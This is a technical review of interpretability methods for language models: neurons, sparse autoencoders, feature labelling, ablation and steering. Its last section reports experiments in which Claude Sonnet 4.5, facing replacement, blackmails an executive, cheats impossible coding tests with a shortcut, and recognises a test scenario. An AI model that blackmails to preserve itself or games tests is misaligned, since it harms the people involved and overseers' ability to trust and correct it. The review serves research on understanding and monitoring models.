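The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear name, an account of a single predicted word would be far too long for a person to read. The study is therefore evidence about how much work a full explanation would take, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are unreadable.

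inneratom-ai also questioned whether the original figure of 7.8% was typical even of the model it came from. That model has a shared expert which runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs about 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

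The router sorts tokens before they reach the expert neurons, and a neuron that receives mostly similar tokens will look selective whatever it does. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. The group hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

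### The text behind the results

The number of things a neuron appears to respond to depends on the text used to test it. A neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes might seem to respond only to Colorado if the sample contains few passages about tornadoes. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pressed this objection against both Goodfire pieces. Safety researchers want interpretability to explain surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text tells them little about the cases they care about most. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on unusual tokens known to cause strange behaviour, on system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model),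 and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. This is a request for more evidence. A neuron that keeps the same job across all these kinds of text would be much safer to rely on than one tested only on typical passages.

### Interference between weights

Even if neurons were perfectly readable, the connections between them could be misleading. In August 2026, before the Goodfire essays appeared, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied this problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They calculated the model's "virtual weights", the direct effect of each unit on another, by multiplying the tables of weights between the two.

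The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the direct route from the current token to the next one has almost 17 million virtual weights, one for each pair of tokens. This route passes through a residual stream of 256 numbers, and all its virtual weights come from two tables of about a million numbers each. The virtual weights therefore cannot all be set independently, and some get values that serve no purpose.

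When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" should lead to "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct route favours "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had earlier studied them only in toy models.

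To find more of them, Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when it is removed. A weight's size predicted neither well. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, which left tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model.

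The "utions" weight is good evidence that compression causes interference in a trained language model. But it connects a token to the output without passing through any neuron, so it isn't evidence about whether neurons are readable. Turner and colleagues assumed that neurons are polysemantic, so they replaced them with learned features, but they didn't test the assumption.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models at or near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, which fits both sets of results. One reason is that the residual stream needs more compression because it is smaller. In Turner and colleagues' model, for example, it has 256 numbers, while the MLP has 1,024 neurons. Linsefors also expects superposition everywhere to create too much noise, and thinks that correcting the errors would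 probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Elhage and colleagues did train small networks that computed absolute values in superposition, so neurons can work this way in principle, but there is disagreement over whether large models benefit from it.

### What counts as one job

The 2023 figures no longer describe language models accurately. Two groups using different methods have found that many neurons can be described briefly, and Tigges and colleagues' simulations show that the descriptions capture part of what the model uses. The share of neurons that are readable is less certain. Cammarata's estimate of 90% is still preliminary, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

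That study will have to define what one job is. The "John" neuron has two jobs if you count the topics that make it fire, but one if you count what it adds. Tigges and colleagues go by a neuron's connections instead, so a neuron that always adds the same word could still have several modes if different earlier neurons drive it for different purposes. It also matters how weak activations are treated. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Someone who counts only the strongest activations would call it a neuron for one ship, but might call it a neuron for travel and technology of the period after counting them all.

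Counting poles separately makes an even bigger difference. The simplest form of superposition in the toy models stored two features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. A neuron that stored opera and boxing this way would be polysemantic by the usual definition, but each pole would represent only one feature. A network can therefore have a high share of clean poles and still have some superposition.

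Cammarata thinks exactly how many things share a neuron matters less than why they share it. The grouping would reveal almost nothing about the network's concepts unless the things had related meanings. Getting the same groupings after training the network several times would not show that their meanings are related, because superposition also produces regular groupings. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their networks were more likely to interfere with each other if they never occurred together.

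The right count also depends on what someone wants to do with the neuron. For predicting the next word, "adds John" is a clear and useful description. But a developer who switched the neuron off to stop a model discussing the password cracker might also weaken its answers about the Gospel of John.

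## Learning a dictionary of features with sparse autoencoders

When no single neuron corresponds to a feature, a researcher has to find the feature's direction before reading it. Sparse autoencoders find candidate directions without labelled examples, by learning a dictionary of directions that can be combined to rebuild the model's activations. The approach comes from the study of vision. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse sums of simple patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Earlier methods searched for the best sum separately for each input, which is too slow for a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder that computes the sum in one step.

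### The algorithm

The original model has finished training, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect one layer's activation at each token.
2. Encode each activation by multiplying it by a table of weights and adding biases, which gives one number per latent.
3. Set the negative numbers to zero. Together with the penalty in step 5, this keeps few latents active.
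4. Decode by multiplying each active latent by its direction in the dictionary and adding up the results.
5. Compare the rebuilt activation with the original, add a penalty for active latents, and adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the total.

In symbols, the basic version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe is:

z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

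loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the original activation, a list of n numbers |
| z | the code: the activations of the m latents, with m usually much larger than n |
| E, b | the encoder's weights and biases, one row of weights and one bias per latent |
| D | the dictionary, with one direction of n numbers per latent |
| c | a list of n constants added to every reconstruction |
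| x̂ | the rebuilt activation |
| ‖x − x̂‖² | the reconstruction error: the squared differences, added up |
| λ | how heavily the penalty counts against the error |

The aim is to limit how many latents are active, but the penalty adds up their strengths instead of counting them. A small change in a weight almost never changes the count, so training would get no signal from it. Training also holds every direction in D at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving all its latents and doubling the directions, without making the code any sparser.

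Training a dictionary for a mid-sized model takes a modest amount of compute. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

### Three directions in a plane

The directions for horror (1, 0), opera (−0.5, 0.87) and boxing (−0.5, −0.87) from the earlier example can serve as a dictionary of three latents for a layer with two dimensions. If the encoder uses the same directions and no biases, each latent's value is the dot product of the layer's activation vector with that latent's direction, with negative results set to zero.

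| Activation | Dot products | Code | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), horror at strength 2 | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.87), horror plus opera | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |

The autoencoder reconstructs the first activation exactly. For the second, the correct two latents are active, but the overlap between their directions halves each reading, as it did earlier, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length.

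Training can move the encoder's weights away from the dictionary directions, but no choice of weights gives the correct value in every case in this example. For the horror latent to equal 1 whether horror appears alone, with opera or with boxing, its weights would have to be perpendicular to both the opera and the boxing directions. Those two directions span the whole plane, so the weights would have to be zero, and the latent would have the same value for every input. A simple encoder is reliable only when features rarely occur together, so the method depends on sparsity.

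The penalty also separates codes that reconstruct the input equally well. Because the three directions add up to zero, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) both rebuild horror plus opera perfectly. The penalty is lower for the first, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 3.5. However, the penalty also makes correct codes smaller. With λ at 0.4, the code with the lowest loss is (0.8, 0, 0) for horror alone at strength 1, and (0.6, 0.6, 0) for horror plus opera. This effect, called shrinkage, would remain even with a perfect encoder, and it adds to the loss of length that comes from overlap.

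### What the variants repair

TopK autoencoders remove the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss no longer favors weaker readings, and the researcher directly chooses how many latents are active. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values of k. In the example above, TopK with k = 2 and the plain encoder would still return (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the overlap remains. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, however complicated the token is. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number over a batch of tokens, so more latents can be active on complicated tokens.

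JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero and readings above it pass through unchanged, so a threshold of 0.3 turns 0.2 into zero but leaves 0.5 as it is. This filters out weak interference without shrinking the strong readings, but it requires more tuning. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the researcher cannot set the number of active latents directly and has to approach the desired number by trial and error.

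Broad concepts tend to split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, address this by training several dictionaries at once. Each dictionary contains the one before it and must rebuild the activation by itself. The smallest has room only for broad concepts, so its latents must remain useful without the narrower ones in the larger dictionaries.

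All of these describe an activation at one point in the model and leave out the computation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed the target. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

This makes it possible to trace connections between layers. The direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one, at the same token, is the first latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the second's encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes the model in general. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied one GPT-2 latent's encoder weights by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Fragments such as "owsky" and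 "zyk" scored highest, which suggested a latent for Polish surnames before they had looked at any text. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. The sample is too small to show an advantage, but the extra information doesn't seem to make transcoder latents harder to interpret.

Cross-layer transcoders extend this by letting each latent contribute to the output of every later MLP block. Barez and colleagues report that when such a transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Crosscoders encode the activations of several layers together into one shared code and rebuild each layer with its own decoder. A crosscoder can therefore represent a concept that persists through ten layers with a single latent, instead of one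 in each of ten separate dictionaries.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a separate code for every token, which can mean millions of readings for one conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a more recent variant that reduces this output by averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and reconstructing the average. In one test, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A language model given the active turn-averaged latents could pick the right turn from a set of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for per-token latents.

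### How researchers measure quality

The simplest measure is the average number of active latents per input, known as L0. Explained variance then shows how much of the variation in the activations survives:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. Suppose the data for the three-direction dictionary contain horror, opera and boxing once each alone and once in each pair, all at strength 1. There are then six different activations, and L0 is 1.5. The single features have no error and each pair has an error of 0.25, so explained variance is 0.875. This is high even though the code gets every strength wrong by half whenever two features occur together.

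The third measure is the model's loss. The researcher puts the rebuilt activation back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and calculates loss recovery, which depends on the baseline, as in the film example. One of Leask and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 small had 768 latents, about 35 of them active on each token. It recovered 91.5% of the loss when the baseline replaced the activation with zeros, but 87.6% when the baseline used the average activation. Loss recovery figures from different papers are comparable only if the baseline is the same.

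None of these measures checks whether an autoencoder has found the right directions. Nobody has a list of the right directions for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. Twenty active directions in 100 dimensions is more crowded than most settings on real models, so the exact percentages may not carry over. In another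 respect the artificial data was easier, because it followed the linear theory perfectly and real activations may not.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Some latents never or almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, these dead latents can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary, so a dictionary's size is only an upper limit on the number of candidate features it contains. Once other latents cover the common patterns, a latent that stays at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training leaves it unchanged. One remedy is to reinitialize dead latents using activations that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. Another, common with TopK, is to add a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

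A dictionary can also miss information when its latents are live. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on inputs where that latent was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information entirely, so a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

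### Splitting and the lack of a unique list

Larger dictionaries also split latents from smaller ones into more specific latents, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. This isn't necessarily a problem, since both dictionaries describe the same text at different levels of detail. But if the dictionary is supposed to list the model's own features, only one level of detail can be correct, and training gives no way to tell which.

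Leask and colleagues argue that the larger dictionary can even be the less fundamental one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape has six, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one for the blue square, which the sparsity penalty favours. To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent they came from out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions,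 so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to him. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise regard the latents as one of the possible decompositions consistent with the evidence.

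The most direct reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026), proves that a unique list of directions exists under three conditions. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most K directions from the list. It must be possible to recover from each activation which directions are active and how strongly. Every combination of K directions must also occur, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reconstruct all the activations with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

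This seems to contradict the blue-square example, where combining two latents into one saved a latent. The two cases differ in the last condition. A single blue-square direction can rebuild only one fixed ratio of blueness to squareness. If the two strengths vary independently, it can't accurately rebuild most blue squares, and the model's separate directions work better. The disagreement therefore depends on how freely the strengths of each model's features vary, which is a factual question. Features that always occur together in the same proportion have no unique decomposition on either account.

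Peng and colleagues also derived the prediction that dictionaries too small to hold the full list should find the most common directions first and keep them as they grow. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

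These results are evidence against the view that a dictionary's contents are arbitrary. They support a stable core of common directions but provide much less evidence about rare ones. The persistent 70% amounts to fewer than 3,000 directions, about 2% of the largest dictionary, and common directions were more likely to persist than rare ones. The test also did not cover language models' internal layers, where most of the claims about features come from.

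### Absorption

A latent can also track its concept well but fail on seemingly arbitrary cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". Instead, a latent specific to the word "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

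The sparsity penalty can keep the latent for a general feature off when a more specific feature is present. Slasher films are always horror films, so suppose a layer represents a slasher film along a "horror" direction and a "slasher" direction, which are at right angles, each at strength 1. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both are active and the penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of activation. If it instead has a latent that points along the sum of the two directions, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, about 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The horror latent then stays off for slasher films, even though the model represents them as horror.

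Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data by making one feature occur only together with another. They also found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests by Karvonen and colleagues, measures absorption by finding the main latents for each first letter and counting the cases where they don't fully capture the letter and other latents compensate. It gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that activates on 95% of tokens starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

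A developer who used a latent to monitor for deception could therefore completely miss a specific kind of deception, even though the latent looked reliable on everything else. In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues could not remove the problem by changing the dictionary's size or sparsity. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. In their embedding dictionaries, the latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. Forcing the code to be too sparse may therefore be partly responsible for absorption, but nobody has yet shown the same recovery on the language-model layers where Chanin and colleagues found the problem.

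### Different runs, different dictionaries

The latents an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other run, each to within about 45 degrees. Two runs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of one run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses some features that people can interpret. Autoencoders with the older penalty on strengths were more consistent across runs than TopK ones.

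In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents fail to reappear from one run to another. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents were less important. Switching off many of them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many because they are active less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mostly mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

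As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. Each run divided that region differently, much as the same plane can be described with different axes. A single unstable latent is therefore a poor candidate for a feature, although the region may still matter for the model's computation. As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and started a new autoencoder from the ones that recurred most often. After a little further training, it reached nearly the usual explained variance.

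The amount of training data also affects stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference dictionary. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. If training stopped when reconstruction levelled off, the dictionary would reconstruct activations well, but few of its latents would have stabilized.

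### Random networks and random dictionaries

A latent could reappear because of regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and training autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. These models had learned nothing, yet in many settings short descriptions of their latents predicted when the latents were active about as well as they did for the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. When the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the descriptions did no better than chance.

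One likely explanation is that words are themselves sparse. Each appears in few places, and even a random network preserves much of that pattern, so a latent can respond to one particular word without any learned computation. The trained models did differ from the random ones in their later layers, where latents depended less on single tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in description scores was also wider for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents reflect learned computation, but their result means that a high average readability score is not enough to identify those latents, or to establish that a dictionary contains any.

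Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, in another they could move only slightly, and in a third the encoder's weights stayed random. On Gemma-2-2B these restricted versions came close to full training:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
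| Readability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Slightly" here means that a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves training a fair amount of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions. The editing result is the most awkward, because intervention is supposed to be the stricter test. An edit that changes the right attribute shows that the chosen latents carry information the model uses, but not that the model divides up that information in the same way, since a different set of directions can carry it just as well. Korznikov and colleagues propose using their restricted versions as a routine control. If a dictionary barely beats them, its readable latents are still candidates worth testing individually, but its scores are no reason to call them the model's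 own features.

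## How a feature gets its label and how the label is tested

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. Researchers name a latent by looking at the text that activates it. Dictionaries can hold millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model examine the text. The label is a hypothesis about what the latent tracks.

### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual procedure:

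1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record each latent's activation at every token.
2. For one latent, choose 40 short passages in which it is active, mark the tokens that activate it, and note how strongly.
3. Show the passages to another language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer, also a language model, and ask which passages should activate the latent.

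One latent was active on "return", "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". The explainer described these as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The last step uses the label as a yes-or-no test of each passage. Precision is the share of passages matching the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating passages that match the label. Suppose this latent activates most strongly on the word "return" itself. The table gives invented counts for three possible labels, using 100 passages that activate the latent (ten from each tenth of its range of strengths) and 100 random passages that don't.

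| Label | Active passages picked out | Inactive passages picked out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "return" | 40 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Going back or reversing | 90 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Movement or change | 95 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

If the 20 strongest passages all contain "return", every label in the table has perfect recall on them. An explainer given only those passages will probably produce the narrowest label, and a test on similar passages will seem to confirm it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to be useful.

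Weak activations carry some signal, so a label should account for them too. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), judges who were given no label had to pick out the one passage in a group that didn't activate the latent. Their accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest.

Precision is also higher on a balanced test set than it would be in ordinary text, where a latent is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Among a million passages, at most 100 would activate the latent. The label "going back or reversing" would fit about 90 of them, but if it also fit 2% of the rest, there would be about 20,000 false positives. Fewer than one in 200 of the passages that fit the label would then activate the latent.

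The choice of test passages affects scores in standard benchmarks too. *SAEBench* uses 14 passages per latent: ten random ones, two of the strongest, and two sampled in proportion to their activation. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 71% right, and a label that fits only the two strongest passages can reach 86%.

Labels can also be tested on single tokens. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, the whole-passage test in the table. They estimated that writing a million labels would cost about $200 and testing them by detection about $5,900.

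Some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects. A latent with a poor score may therefore still have a simple description, based on its effects rather than the text that activates it.

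In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers reviewed labels for latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384 latents. By this method, 45–51% were judged well explained, and most of the others were judged to have no coherent pattern. These shares are rough, because each researcher gave final verdicts on only 85 to 106 latents, and the classifier was much less accurate than the researchers on a reference set. Using scores alone, however, led to 58% of the incoherent latents in that set being passed as well explained.

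One expert also found a latent that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. This looks like the absorption described earlier. The label for the "state" latent was accurate, so the expert could see the problem only by comparing the two latents.

### A coffee latent that activates on coffins

Many researchers look up labels in public databases instead of writing their own. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far these labels can be trusted. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a public dictionary of about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They checked which words in their own sentences activated a latent, then steered the model by raising or lowering that latent's activation.

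A latent in layer 18 matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket".

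The activations and steering results are consistent with each other but not with the label. Ronge and colleagues count this against the claim that dictionaries extract human concepts, since the latent represents a sequence of letters. But a sequence of letters can also be named, so the latent may be a feature with the wrong label. Coffee is probably much more common than coffins in the text used to produce the label, so the explainer may have had few examples that showed the difference.

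Other labels failed in different ways:

| Label | What activated the latent |
|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure" in general, including in photography |
| Morocco and related concepts | The letters "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", even "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| Climate change and its impacts | About 97% of all tokens |

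Two other latents, in layers 6 and 19, had exactly the same label as the coffin latent but different activations and effects. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee labels. The researchers chose ten words to suit each label, but these words often activated the other coffee latents more than the intended one.

Steering was also sensitive to strength. Raising a tennis latent a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and raising it further changed it to tennis. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strength 6. Ronge and colleagues kept the random seed fixed, so a small amount of steering could have changed the first sampled word and with it the rest of the text. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much of the change came from the latent.

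The researchers chose their cases as examples, so the study doesn't measure how often labels fail. It does show that nobody can tell a good label from a bad one just by reading it. The researchers recommend paying less attention to what activates a latent and more to the effects of changing it.

### What ablation and steering can establish

Ablation and steering both edit an activation while the model is running. If *a* is the activation, *d* the latent's direction and *z* the latent's activation on this input, the edits are:

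ablation: a − zd

steering: a + αd

Ablation removes the latent's contribution. Steering adds the latent's direction, scaled by a chosen amount α that can be positive or negative. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher compares the output with the original.

Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether adding it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A latent can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a recommender promotes a film if either of two neurons is active. Each neuron is sufficient, but neither is necessary when both are active, so switching them off one at a time would make both look useless. If the recommender instead needs both neurons, switching off either one stops the promotion, but turning on only one has no effect.

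Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, so a weak effect doesn't show that the removed part had a minor role. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and later components made up for some of the lost effect. The amount of compensation varied from input to input.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because pushing almost any latent hard enough can make the model produce a recognisable kind of text. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how much the model's predictions change. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering direction a "control handle". It changes the behaviour, but it may combine several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

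### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with the names of emotions and looked for the matching directions. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. The direction for "desperate" was the average activation over the stories about desperate characters minus the average over the stories for all emotions, with patterns that also varied in neutral text removed.

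A name chosen in advance may not fit its direction, because the stories for one emotion may have other things in common. The researchers therefore checked the directions on a large collection of other documents, and the passages with the strongest readings illustrated the right emotions. They also varied single numbers, such as the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. The readings changed with how alarming the message was, though its wording stayed almost the same.

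The next experiments tested whether the directions affect behaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a coding task, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The steering strength was 5% of the activation's typical size.

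| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut in the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often for it to produce blackmail. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In the example transcript, steering towards "desperate" led to cheating without any visible sign of emotion, so a reader would not have noticed the cause.

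These results are good evidence that adding the "desperate" direction is enough to make both behaviours more common, but weaker evidence that the behaviours depend on it. Steering away from a direction can push the activation along it below zero, which is different from removing it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" also reduced blackmail, so a fall in the blackmail rate could have several causes.

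The measure can also mislead. Strong steering towards "angry" lowered the blackmail rate, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

An experiment on preferences links what the directions track more closely to what they do. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to rate each activity. "Blissful" was more active on activities that the model preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and "hostile" on those it avoided (−0.74). Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's activity and the model's preferences before steering predicted the size and sign of the steering effect well (r = 0.85).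 A direction that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Why similar latents have different effects

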